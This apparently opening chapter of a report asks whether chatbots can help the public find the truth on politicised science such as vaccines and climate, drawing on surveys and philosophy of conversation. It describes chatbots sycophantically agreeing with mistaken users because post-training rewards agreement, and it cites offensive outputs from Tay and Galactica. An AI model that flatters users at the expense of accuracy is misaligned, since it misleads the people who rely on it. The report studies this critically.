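# Chatbots in public discussion of politicised science: whether they can help people find the truth together

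## The argument and its background

A chatbot is a conversational product built on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok combine a model with instructions, filters and search tools added by the developer. People use them to settle questions of fact, including politically contentious ones about climate, vaccines and the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some argue that chatbots designed to be good conversational partners could make public debate about such questions more truthful.

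Suppose two sisters disagree about the false claim that the COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 46% had heard the claim. The share who called it "definitely false" had fallen to 39%, from 47% three years earlier. The elder sister half believes the claim. The younger asks a chatbot, gets four paragraphs on why it is wrong, and pastes them into the family group chat. The elder might read them and change her mind. She might also ask a chatbot herself, in slightly different words, and get an answer she likes better, or conclude that her sister now has a machine to argue for her.

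Many people are unsure, like the elder sister. On each of the four false vaccine claims in KFF's poll, at least half of adults chose "probably true" or "probably false" rather than a definite answer. If conversation can help anyone, it is presumably these people.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. This stage trains the model to produce text that resembles its training text, which includes both careful epidemiology and forum posts about vaccine plots. According to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study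 from the Washington think tank Brookings, much of the training text comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. If a model at this stage is given the first half of a conspiracy post, it will write a passable second half.

Post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, teaches it which answers to prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, such that

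P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

and they adjust the chatbot until it produces answers with high scores.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and training on the raters' score can encourage it. Suppose raters value accuracy but also slightly prefer to hear that they are right, so that the score is r = a × accuracy + b × agreement, with a and b both positive. When the user is right, the same answer raises both terms, and nobody notices the second. But the terms conflict when the user is wrong, and training then favours the agreeable answer whenever b times the gain in agreement exceeds a times the loss in accuracy. This can happen without anyone intending it. It gets worse when raters cannot check the facts, because errors they miss do not lower the score. People do seem to like agreement, as Brookings notes that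 users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. The size of b for any deployed chatbot would have to be measured.

The answer on the younger sister's screen depends on more than the trained model. The developer usually places instructions, which she does not see, before her question. Many chatbots also search when asked a question. The software turns her words into search queries and adds passages from the results to the model's input before the model answers. This lets a chatbot discuss events from after its training, but it also makes the answer dependent on whatever the search returned. Grok, which the company xAI builds into the social network X, draws on live discussions there, as Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs explain in *Asking Grok* (2026).

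Developers can quickly change an answer they dislike. In July 2025 a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI, apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. The next day's version named birth rates too low to replace the population. Brookings says the most likely cause of Grok's political shifts is fine-tuning, a form of post-training.

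### What makes a question politicised

In this report, politicised science means an empirical question on which people's answers, or their trust in the experts, divide along political lines. One question can be politicised without the whole field becoming so. In a January 2026 poll, for example, KFF (2026) found large majorities confident that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) and polio vaccines are safe, while partisans divided over the COVID-19, flu and hepatitis B vaccines for children. KFF also reports that Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to trust US health agencies on vaccine safety, but that fewer than half of either party are confident that the agencies base their decisions on science.

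A question can be uncertain without being politicised. In the first year of a new vaccine, nobody knows how long its protection will last, and experts may disagree sharply, but knowing how someone votes would not help you guess their answer. A purely moral question, such as whether the state may require vaccination for school, differs from a politicised scientific one because no measurement would settle it, even though parties can fight over it bitterly. In practice, people's moral and factual views are linked, since anyone who opposes a mandate has a motive to conclude that the vaccine is dangerous.

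Calling a question politicised also doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. The claim about vaccine deaths is false, for example, while the origin of the pandemic is still open. A chatbot would therefore make mistakes if it treated every politicised question as a toss-up or always announced a winner.

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups in what they believe or want on a given question. For example, in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. The gap was about as wide, but the parties had changed places. The presidency changed hands in between, which seems a likelier explanation than either party learning something new about regulating AI.

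Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, regardless of the issue. The elder sister shows it if she would rather not have a neighbour to dinner once she learns how he votes, before she has heard his opinion on anything. Either kind of polarisation can change without the other. For example, people may come to agree about vaccine deaths but like one another no better. Dislike can also keep people from weighing evidence fairly, because they may judge a forwarded answer by the politics of the person who sent it.

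### An early statement of the hope

The idea that chatbots might help with such quarrels is nearly as old as the chatbots themselves. Sanders and Hendricks (2023) applied it to climate science in *AI could reshape climate communication*, published in *Eos*, a magazine for earth scientists, in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They observed that climate experts work in research institutions that few people can reach, whereas a chatbot could give almost anyone unlimited time with something like an expert.

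They did not expect access alone to do much. They wrote that "information is not enough" because people often reject a finding when the action it points to, such as giving up fossil fuels, seems to clash with their identity or values. They thought discussion might help where facts did not, and that a chatbot would have more time for it than a busy scientist. A chatbot can also start from what the person already understands, and its developers can instruct it to keep an even tone with a sceptic who would exasperate a human. Some users might ask it questions they would be embarrassed to put to an expert. People who regard climate scientists as biased might also consider a chatbot more objective, provided that its makers had earned their trust.

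The essay was a proposal that called for experiments. Its evidence that chatbots were becoming competent included OpenAI's report that GPT-4 achieved 70% accuracy on a school physics examination, up from 25% for GPT-3.5. Sanders and Hendricks acknowledged that chatbots at the time invented citations and sounded confident when they should not have. They also warned that AI systems might polarise politically as people do, because people build them and write the text they learn from.

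By 2025 there was some evidence for that last warning. Gab and Truth Social, two social networks with conservative audiences, had their own chatbots. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that X users who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity, a rival chatbot. This sorting came about a little differently from how the essay described, however. It had less to do with training text than with companies building chatbots for one side and users choosing the ones they found agreeable.

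### The argument

Spelled out, the hope becomes an argument with five premises:

1. People take politicised questions to chatbots and carry the answers into public discussion.
2. A chatbot can meet the norms of a good conversational partner.
3. It can say what the evidence supports, and say it to every user.
4. People with political stakes revise their beliefs in response.
5. These revisions add up to a public that corrects its errors better.

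Therefore, building chatbots to be good conversational partners improves collective truth-seeking, the process by which a public uses evidence and criticism to find and correct its errors.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The third does not follow from the second, even though we expect good conversational partners to tell us the truth. A sycophantic chatbot is pleasant company, and many users would rate it highly. The words "to every user" mean that the elder sister, who asks her question in a suspicious tone, must get the same substance as the younger, who asks in a scornful one.

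Premise 4 is about people with political stakes because their errors are harder to correct, so evidence that chatbots correct errors people don't mind giving up would not establish it. Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4. Even if chatbots brought public beliefs together, the public might agree on a mistake or stop producing the criticism that catches mistakes.

The word "improves" also needs a comparison. If the younger sister had not asked a chatbot, she might have used a search engine, asked her doctor or scrolled through social media. A chatbot that is usually right could be better than social media but worse than her doctor.

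### How many people ask, and about what

The first half of premise 1 is easier to support than the second. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults used chatbots, compared with 33% in the summer of 2024, though the wording of the question had changed somewhat. About a quarter used them daily. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42%. In addition, 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so many people get a machine-written answer without looking for one.

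Fewer people use chatbots for news. Pew's 2026 survey put the share of Americans who do so at 13%. An earlier Pew survey, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, found that 9% got news this way often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. The earlier total of 25% is probably higher because that survey offered "rarely" as an answer, and so counted occasional users whom the later one missed. None of these figures should be relied on to within a few points.

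Weekly use of chatbots for news rose internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The growth was mostly in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette (2026) notes that use is not rising in the UK or the US. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. People with strong political commitments are over-represented among those who use chatbots for news, which is relevant to premise 1. Of those who place themselves very far to the left, 16% use chatbots for news, as do 15% of those very far to the right. The Reuters Institute explains this by their greater interest in news. A third of those who use chatbots for news have had one assess the reliability of a news source, and 42% ask follow-up questions.

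The best survey of chatbot use for politics itself is getting old, and its figures probably understate use today. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32% had looked for information on politics or current affairs before the vote, which the researchers calculate as 13% of eligible voters. But when the same respondents named their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% mentioned chatbots.

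Health questions are much more common. KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults consult AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and that 56% of adults feel confident they can tell whether the information it gives them is true. Two months later, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% had used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as working out the cause of symptoms (25%) or making sense of laboratory results (20%). Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful. None of the eight purposes involves a disputed claim, so the survey doesn't measure how often people ask chatbots politicised questions.

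According to a KFF poll, 35% of adults who use AI for health advice at least weekly think it is probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never do. The association remains after controlling for age, race, education and party, and it is awkward for the argument that chatbots can help people find the truth. But it doesn't establish that chatbots cause the false belief. Chatbots may be misleading people, but people who already doubt their doctors may also be more likely to use them, and the poll did not record what any chatbot had told them.

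### Carrying the answers to others

The second half of premise 1 has thinner support, most of it from X, where Grok replies in public to anyone who tags it. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies inside an existing thread. In 17.8% the user wanted a claim verified, and in 12.5% the user was debating, either by challenging a view or by looking for arguments to support one. Politics figured in 38% of exchanges, science in 22% and health in 9%, with some overlap. These shares are approximate, because a language model assigned the labels and matched human readers only fairly well. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions, less than half of Bobek's figure for verification. Differences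 in definition and language may account for the gap. Either way, the absolute number is large. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that by March 2026, tens of thousands of X users a day were asking Grok to check something.

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or responses, and 77% of users had called on Grok only once. They suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. This seems right for the typical reply, though we can learn little from a median about the rare reply beneath a post that millions read. Users can also ask "is this true?" to heckle a politician rather than to find something out. *‘Grok, is this true?’ (2026)*, a study of 525 replies that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the election of May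 2025, found that most were negative in tone and about 1% were positive.

Grok is also an unusual chatbot to generalise from. According to Pew Research Center, 8% of American adults use it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. People ask ChatGPT most of their questions in private. When people repeat those answers in a family group chat, at a school-board meeting or over dinner, they leave no public trace, and none of these usage surveys measured how often that happens. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a US polling project, comes closest, because one of its questions lists preparing for arguments as a possible reason for consulting a chatbot about politics. But preparing for an argument is different from having one, and nobody yet knows how common the younger sister's behaviour is.

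## What a good conversational partner does, and whether a chatbot can be one

Nobody knows how often people repeat a chatbot's answers to one another, but the answers are only worth repeating if the chatbot converses well. Premise 2 is that a chatbot can meet the norms of a good conversational partner. Philosophers have given fairly detailed accounts of those norms for people, but they disagree about whether the norms apply to a machine that may not believe anything it writes.

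### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, saw conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers should contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and not much more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and be clear, avoiding obscure or ambiguous wording and needless length (manner). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2023) apply the principle and its maxims to chatbots in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence*.

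Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the sun is causing global warming.

| Maxim | A reply that keeps to it | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "No. The sun's output has not risen over the past few decades, while the earth has kept warming. The main cause is greenhouse gases, mostly from burning coal, oil and gas." | "No." |
| Quality | "The sun does affect the climate, and it may have added a little to the warming early in the twentieth century. It can't explain the warming since then." | "Yes. Astronomers have now traced most of the warming to an unusually strong solar cycle." |
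| Relation | "No. If the sun were the cause, the upper atmosphere should have warmed too, and it has cooled." | "Many people worry about the climate. Here are five ways to cut your heating bill." |
| Manner | "No. Satellites measure how much energy reaches us from the sun, and it has not gone up." | "The vertical profile of the temperature response is inconsistent with solar forcing." |

Some of the bad replies would be fine in other contexts. "No" would be enough in a pub quiz, and a climatologist might prefer the last reply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue more generally that the maxims have some force in nearly every conversation, but what satisfies them depends on the context.

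A sycophantic reply can satisfy three of Grice's four maxims. If a user writes that the sun must be to blame for global warming, a chatbot can agree in two clear, relevant sentences of the right length, and break only the maxim of quality, which requires truthfulness. A user who cannot check the facts will not notice the error.

A reply can also mislead without containing a false sentence. "Scientists are still studying the sun's effect on the climate" is true. But a reader who assumes the chatbot is cooperating will expect it to give the answer if there is one, and so will conclude that nobody knows. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning implicature.

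Cooperation also always serves a purpose, which need not be finding the truth. If the elder sister wants help winning an argument about vaccine deaths, a chatbot that accepts her purpose will supply the best-sounding points for her side. The maxim of quality still rules out false points, but giving her only the true points that favour her side would be cooperative in Grice's sense. Premise 2 therefore supports the larger argument only if the user and the chatbot are trying to find something out.

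### Five kinds of utterance

Developers often improve chatbots by removing faults such as insults, stereotypes and errors. Kasirzadeh (University of Edinburgh) and Gabriel (the AI company DeepMind) object that a developer could keep fixing faults indefinitely without working out what good speech is. Their own account begins with a standard classification of utterances into five kinds, each with its own test of success.

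- An assertive describes the world, as in "the sun's output has not risen". It is true if the world is that way and false if it isn't.
- A directive tries to get the listener to do something, as in "have your child vaccinated". A good one depends on a correct view of which means lead to which ends, and the end must be one that the listener has reason to pursue.
- An expressive reports the speaker's state of mind, as in "I'm worried about the climate too". This seems to presuppose a mind, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of expressives from chatbots. They would allow a therapy chatbot to write "I'm sorry to hear that" if it helps the patient and nobody hides what the patient is talking to.
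- A performative changes something just because someone with authority says it, as when a head of state declares war. Chatbots almost never have the authority. If one declares a controversy closed, the controversy carries on.
- A commissive commits the speaker to a future action, as in "I'll tell you if the evidence changes". It is valid if the speaker keeps the commitment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel doubted that chatbots without lasting memory could do so. Some chatbots now keep notes between conversations and can run tasks on a schedule, so a few such promises have become possible to keep.

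No single measure of accuracy covers everything a chatbot's reply does. A reply about vaccines may state a finding, recommend a jab and express sympathy for a nervous parent, but a fact-checker could mark only the finding as true or false. The recommendation might be bad advice for a child with a particular allergy even if every fact in the reply is right.

### Different ideals for science, democracy and fiction

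Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the maxims change from one domain to another. They describe three domains, each with its own purpose and ideals that follow from that purpose.

Scientific discourse serves to explain, predict and control. Its ideals include fit with the evidence, simplicity, internal coherence, consistency with other knowledge and accurate prediction. These ideals can conflict. For example, a complicated curve may fit a set of measurements better than a straight line but be harder to understand. How strictly the ideals apply depends on the setting. A journal article needs support for nearly every claim, a school textbook may simplify, and two scientists planning their next project can trade hunches. In all of these settings, speakers should keep established facts apart from opinions. A chatbot can fail badly at this. Meta trained its chatbot Galactica on 48 million scientific papers,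 textbooks and similar sources, but withdrew the public version in November 2022 after three days because some prompts led it to produce incorrect, racist or sexist text.

Democratic discourse lets people who disagree live and act together. Its main virtue is civility, meaning speech that communicates respect, tolerance and consideration. Theories of democracy agree that civility at least rules out insults, threats and deliberate attempts to wreck public discussion. They also tend to value honesty about one's own opinions and a willingness to give reasons. More demanding theories add that citizens should argue only from assumptions that the whole population shares. Democratic discourse also includes claims about people's needs, their identities and the good of the community, which facts alone cannot settle. Chatbots can fail at civility. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter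 in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because its messages were obscene and inflammatory.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want developers to hold chatbots to democratic norms, partly because the way chatbots talk may influence how people talk to one another. They want this even though they do not think a chatbot is a citizen. In their view, it has no right to free speech, and nobody has to tolerate its supposed opinions.

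Creative exchange serves originality, self-expression and beauty, so truth matters much less and civility somewhat less. A chatbot may also make promises or express grief while playing a character. Suppose a playwright asks for a monologue by a man who is certain that the vaccines killed his brother. A good monologue will contain false sentences, and the playwright knows why they are there. But if somebody pastes it into a family group chat without saying where it came from, the family will read it as a real person's testimony.

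### Should we close coal plants to stop warming?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that real conversations mix the domains, and give political satire as an example. Politicised science is a more awkward mixture. In satire, everyone more or less knows that the writer is bending the rules, but someone who asks "Should we close coal plants to stop warming?" is asking both a scientific question and a democratic one, and may not know which part is which.

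The words "to stop warming" imply that closing the plants would stop it. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, so closing the plants would slow warming, but oil, gas and other sources would continue to add to it. How much it would slow depends on what replaces the coal and on whether "we" means a town, a country or the world. All of this falls under the scientific ideals. A chatbot that doesn't correct the assumption can leave the user with a false belief even if every sentence in its reply is true.

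Deciding whether a plant should close also means weighing the effects. If it closes, its workers lose their jobs, electricity prices may change, people downwind breathe cleaner air, and future generations get a slightly cooler planet. Measurement can't determine how much each of these matters. Under the democratic ideals, a chatbot should take the worker's concerns as seriously as the campaigner's and treat neither as a fool.

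A chatbot can go wrong by applying either set of ideals to the whole question. "The science says we must close them" presents a judgement about jobs and future people as if it were a finding. "Some people think coal warms the planet, others disagree, and every view deserves respect" makes the opposite mistake, because it gives claims the equal respect owed to people, even though some claims may have much more support than others. The more demanding kind of civility would require this second mistake. It lets citizens argue only from assumptions that everyone shares, so nobody could appeal to the finding that humans are warming the planet once it had become politicised and many people rejected it. A developer would do better to adopt only the minimum that all the theories accept.

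The natural remedy is to separate the factual part of the answer from the value judgement. A chatbot might reply: "Closing coal plants would slow warming but wouldn't stop it by itself. How much it helps depends on who does it and what replaces the coal. Whether it is worth doing depends on how you weigh slower warming and cleaner air against lost jobs and the cost of new power. I can go through the evidence on any of these." This reply is almost all assertives, corrects the false assumption and tells the user which part is for her to judge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hope that chatbots will help in this way, by making clear what kind of conversation the user is having when she has not thought about it.

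Even the factual half of the answer contains some values, however. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when they have enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel follow the philosophers Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas in arguing that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Douglas's example, regulators who demand a great deal of evidence before calling a chemical toxic protect its producers from false alarms but expose consumers to more risk. Similarly, an engineer who says that the grid will be reliable without coal has decided how sure she needs to be, and she might decide differently if she feared delay more than blackouts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend that chatbots be able to state such judgements when needed, which here might take one more sentence about what the engineer means by "reliable".

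They do not say which ideals should take priority when some conflict, leaving that to public discussion and further research. They also call their overview of each domain impressionistic. The ideals make a good checklist for judging a reply to the coal question, but someone, at present mostly the developer, still has to decide how much of the reply should go to emissions and how much to jobs.

### Answering for what one says

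A human partner can also defend what she says if someone challenges it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of communication around this, and Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, asks how chatbots fare under it. In Habermas's account, anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding claims three things at once: that what she says is true, that it is right by norms she shares with her listeners, and that she is sincere. He calls these validity claims, and listeners may dispute any of them.

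Suppose a woman says at a town meeting, "The plant is warming the planet and we ought to close it." A neighbour might dispute the truth of what she said by answering that the plant makes no difference to the climate. He might dispute its rightness by saying that she has no business asking miners to give up their wages. Or he might cast doubt on her sincerity by pointing out that she owns shares in a wind farm. She can answer the first challenge with evidence, the second by defending the norm she relied on, and the third by selling the shares.

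A chatbot could produce the same sentence. But Monti argues that it could not fully answer for any of the three claims, because each depends on a relation it lacks: to the natural world, to a society of equals and to an inner life.

Monti's case is weakest on truth. He says that a chatbot has no experience of the world against which to check its statements, which are related only by probability to what people wrote in its training text. But the woman at the meeting, like nearly everyone, depends on other people's reports for what she knows about global temperatures, and a chatbot that searches can at least show which reports it has drawn on. Monti agrees that this kind of explanation would help, because it would treat users as people with a right to reasons, though he thinks it would still fall short of dialogue. He also distinguishes it from a chatbot merely writing more text that resembles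 an explanation. The distinction matters because the neighbour can read a source for himself, while a plausible account of why the model gave an answer may have nothing to do with how it arrived at it.

Rightness is harder for a chatbot, because it doesn't live in the town and has no wages to lose, though it can report that most people accept a norm or write an argument for one. It also can't change the norms it follows. In Monti's example, a developer bans certain words, and the chatbot can't use them or revise the ban. Monti also thinks a chatbot has no sincerity for the listener to test. People judge sincerity by comparing what a speaker says about her feelings with what she does, and in his view chatbots have no feelings or preferences for their words to match.

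How much this matters depends on the reply. A user can check most of the claims in the split answer to the coal question, and the answer leaves the judgement to her. If the chatbot had urged her to join a campaign, or told her it cared deeply about the outcome, it would have been making claims it could not back up.

Habermas also contrasts speech that aims at understanding with strategic speech, in which the speaker chooses words to serve some other end. People do both, but training shapes a chatbot's words towards ends its developer chose, such as approval from raters, and the user cannot see those ends in the text. Monti worries that political actors could exploit this by controlling the vocabulary chatbots offer people for thinking about their own interests. A chatbot that always wrote "climate crisis", or always wrote "affordable energy" when it meant coal, might influence users without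 stating anything false.

### The case that a chatbot is not a participant

Grice's theory is hard to apply to chatbots because it refers throughout to what speakers believe and intend. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly describes two claims that he finds plausible but in tension. The first is that, given how developers build chatbots, we have no good reason to say that they have beliefs, intentions or knowledge. The second is that they can sustain sophisticated conversations. He cites tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT matched human performance on ten of twelve psycholinguistic tasks, and chatbots have become much more fluent since.

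The tension is sharpest over implicature. On Grice's account, a speaker implies something only if the listener must suppose that she believes it in order to see her as cooperating, and she expects the listener to be able to work this out. A chatbot without beliefs therefore implied nothing when it wrote that scientists were still studying the sun, even though the user came away with the wrong idea. Humans talking to a chatbot face a similar difficulty. If the elder sister sarcastically types "Oh, I'm sure the vaccine is perfectly safe", she cannot, strictly speaking, have implied her doubts, because the chatbot is incapable of supposing anything, although it will probably still respond to them.

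Connolly thinks that theories of conversation need more work, but he doesn't conclude that the conversation is an illusion. In his closing pages he calls chatbots "genuinely linguistic conversational participants". Someone who wants to deny that chatbots are participants could take a premise from his argument, but would need a further argument about what participation requires.

Pressly's workshop draft, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* (2026), offers one for democratic deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons about what their laws should be. Pressly asks whether citizens could deliberate with an AI, rather than just use it to assist a human discussion, as the Habermas Machine does by drafting statements that a group might agree on. He imagines Citibot, a publicly owned chatbot that is free to everyone and at least as good at deliberating as people are, so that his objections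 don't depend on the faults of current products. Citibot is patient and knowledgeable, and it can find the point in an angry, rambling speech.

Pressly argues that Citibot would still fail as a partner. Two citizens who disagree can each recognise that they might have been born in the other's position, but nobody could have been born a computer program. Citizens also have equal standing, whereas a user summons Citibot, gives it orders and closes the window when she has had enough. Citizens have to live under the laws they debate, and the state can punish them for breaking those laws. An engineer can modify or delete Citibot, but nobody can punish it. Finally, citizens share a world, so when someone walks away from an argument on the bus, the other passenger is still there, talking to other people and perhaps voting.

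This is a strong case against treating a chatbot as a partner in self-government, but it does not show that a chatbot is a poor partner for finding things out. Suppose the sisters are American and write to a climate scientist in Norway. She has no vote in their state, its coal laws will never bind her, and they can stop answering her emails at any time. She may still be the best person to ask about the sun. One of Pressly's criteria still seems to matter here. The scientist has a reputation to lose and colleagues who will criticise her if she is wrong, which gives the sisters some reason to believe her. If they ask a chatbot instead, they have to look for that kind of accountability elsewhere.

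Pressly's second argument is about people who use AI only as an aid or for practice. He fears they may come to find their relatives slow and unreasonable by comparison, and lose the skill of weighing arguments for themselves. They may also become ruder, because insulting a chatbot has no consequences. Most of his evidence comes from related cases, such as an MIT study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. He calls the dangers highly plausible but unlikely to be catastrophic. If he is right, chatbots could be excellent conversational partners and still leave people worse at talking to each other, so his argument counts more against premise 5 than premise 2.

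### Testimony without a witness

Philosophers call it testimony when someone learns something because another person told them. Most of what anyone knows about vaccines or the climate comes from testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that the standard theories reserve the term for people. These theories require a witness who intends to inform, can be judged as a responsible agent, and can properly be trusted, which includes being able to betray that trust. Freiman agrees that chatbots meet none of these conditions. But people do acquire beliefs from them, and he reports that a conversation with ChatGPT about immigration changed his own views on affirmative action.

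He therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a proposition p from a chatbot by AI-testimony if:

1. the chatbot's output states p, or allows the person to infer it;
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
3. the person perceives the output much as she would perceive a human's testimony that p; and
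4. p is true.

The second condition excludes recorded railway announcements and a text message from one's brother that a phone reads aloud. The definition has no condition about reliability. Suppose a chatbot picks its answers at random and happens to say, correctly, that the sun is not causing global warming. All four conditions hold, but most philosophers would deny that the user now knows this, because she was merely lucky. We can use the definition to classify a chatbot's statement, but someone deciding whether to believe the statement would need to know how often the chatbot is right.

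Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. He admits there are many of them and leaves the division of blame for later work. A wrong answer about coal might come from the training text, raters who missed similar errors, the developer's instructions or a bad web page. He also recalls the historian Steven Shapin's account of science in seventeenth-century England, where people relied on the word of gentlemen partly because they thought gentlemen were free of the economic pressures that might tempt others to lie. A chatbot is not free of those pressures, since the company behind it has customers to please.

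### Make-believe speakers and instruments

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) defends a view further from common sense. It argues that, on widely held theories of meaning, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because the system has no intention to communicate and follows no linguistic conventions. Users give the words meaning by treating them as the speech of a fictional character. The words serve as props, which can work regardless of what their maker intended. For example, an actor playing Brutus can use a banana as a dagger, even though the farmer didn't grow it for that purpose.

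Mallory offers this as an alternative to the view that people who talk to chatbots are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought she had fallen for an illusion. Mallory thinks she more likely knew what ELIZA was and wanted privacy to write about personal matters, much as a theatregoer can weep for a character without believing anyone has died.

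People can learn facts from this kind of make-believe. A pocket calculator doesn't mean anything by the marks on its screen, but we read them as numbers and learn sums from them because they reliably match the right answers. Mallory suggests we can learn from chatbots in a similar way, to the extent that their design and training data deserve trust. He limits his theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, since later systems might have real intentions.

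The comparison with calculators shows what we would need from a chatbot. A calculator gives the same total to the taxpayer and the tax inspector. If it gave each of them the figure they were hoping for, nobody could learn anything from it. Sycophancy is the same kind of fault. The make-believe theory also assumes that the user knows she is dealing with a machine. Mallory accepts that people who argue with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is human, are simply mistaken. The elder sister would be making the same mistake if the younger one pasted in the four paragraphs as her own writing.

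### Judging a chatbot by its conduct

A simpler reply to the sceptics is that a speaker's conduct can meet the norms of conversation regardless of what, if anything, is going on in its mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer this reading of their own claims and take no position on whether AI systems could have minds. A car's navigation system, for example, can name the right turning at the right moment in very few words, whether or not it has beliefs.

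Three of Grice's maxims apply easily to chatbots, because anyone with a transcript can judge whether a reply was long enough, relevant and clear. The fourth, quality, needs rewriting because Grice's version refers to the speaker's beliefs. A version for chatbots might rule out statements that are false or that the available evidence doesn't support. The standard would then be truthfulness, which compares statements with the world, rather than honesty, which compares them with the speaker's beliefs.

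We can also apply the idea of implicature to chatbots if we ask what a reasonable reader would take from their words. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher whose work Freiman discusses, counts a communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or if others reasonably take it to do so. She restricts testimony to persons, but the second half of her definition doesn't obviously need that restriction. If we apply that half to chatbots, the reply about scientists still studying the sun conveyed that nobody knows the cause of the warming, and the chatbot's developer should count it as an error. Connolly mentions another approach, from the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who replace intentions with "objectives" that a machine could have without being conscious. He finds it promising but notes that it does not yet explain implicature.

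Some utterances depend so much on the speaker's attitude that good conduct cannot make up for its absence. An apology without regret is empty, and so is "you've persuaded me" from a chatbot that will write it to anyone who pushes hard enough. Promises are a partial exception, since a chatbot might do what it said it would. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise that chatbots avoid most such utterances, and a chatbot can answer a question about the climate without them.

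### Participant or useful source

A full participant in a conversation makes claims of her own, answers for them, and can change her mind when others give her reasons. A useful source is anything a person can consult to learn something, such as a thermometer or an encyclopedia. Monti and Pressly give good reasons to doubt that a chatbot is a full participant. Freiman and Mallory share many of those doubts, but explain how it could still be a useful source.

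Premise 2 requires only that the chatbot be a useful source, because the next two premises don't require it to believe anything. They are that the chatbot says what the evidence supports and that people revise their beliefs in response. An encyclopedia would not be enough, since it cannot notice that the person asking about coal has assumed that closing the plants would stop global warming, or give a shorter answer to someone who already knows the basics. The chatbot has to do these things, keep to the maxims and remain civil with someone who is rude to it. None of the philosophical objections shows that a machine couldn't, so premise 2 is plausible if that is all "partner" means. Anyone who wants chatbots to deliberate alongside citizens needs a much stronger premise, and still has to answer Pressly.

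The weaker reading makes the later premises harder to support. Suppose the elder sister finds a real mistake in a chatbot's answer and the chatbot admits it. A person she had corrected might stop repeating the mistake and warn others about it. The chatbot may well give the same wrong answer to the next user, unless its developer hears of the error and fixes it. In that case her criticism has improved only one conversation, whereas collective truth-seeking depends on criticism reaching other people.

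A person also has to answer for what the chatbot says. The developer can do part of this, but when the younger sister pastes the four paragraphs into the family group chat, she is the one making the claims. Her sister can ask her whether they are true, what gives her the right to lecture the family, and whether she really means it. She can answer the last two questions, but she can answer the first only if she has checked the paragraphs.

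## What a truthful answer is when the science is politicised

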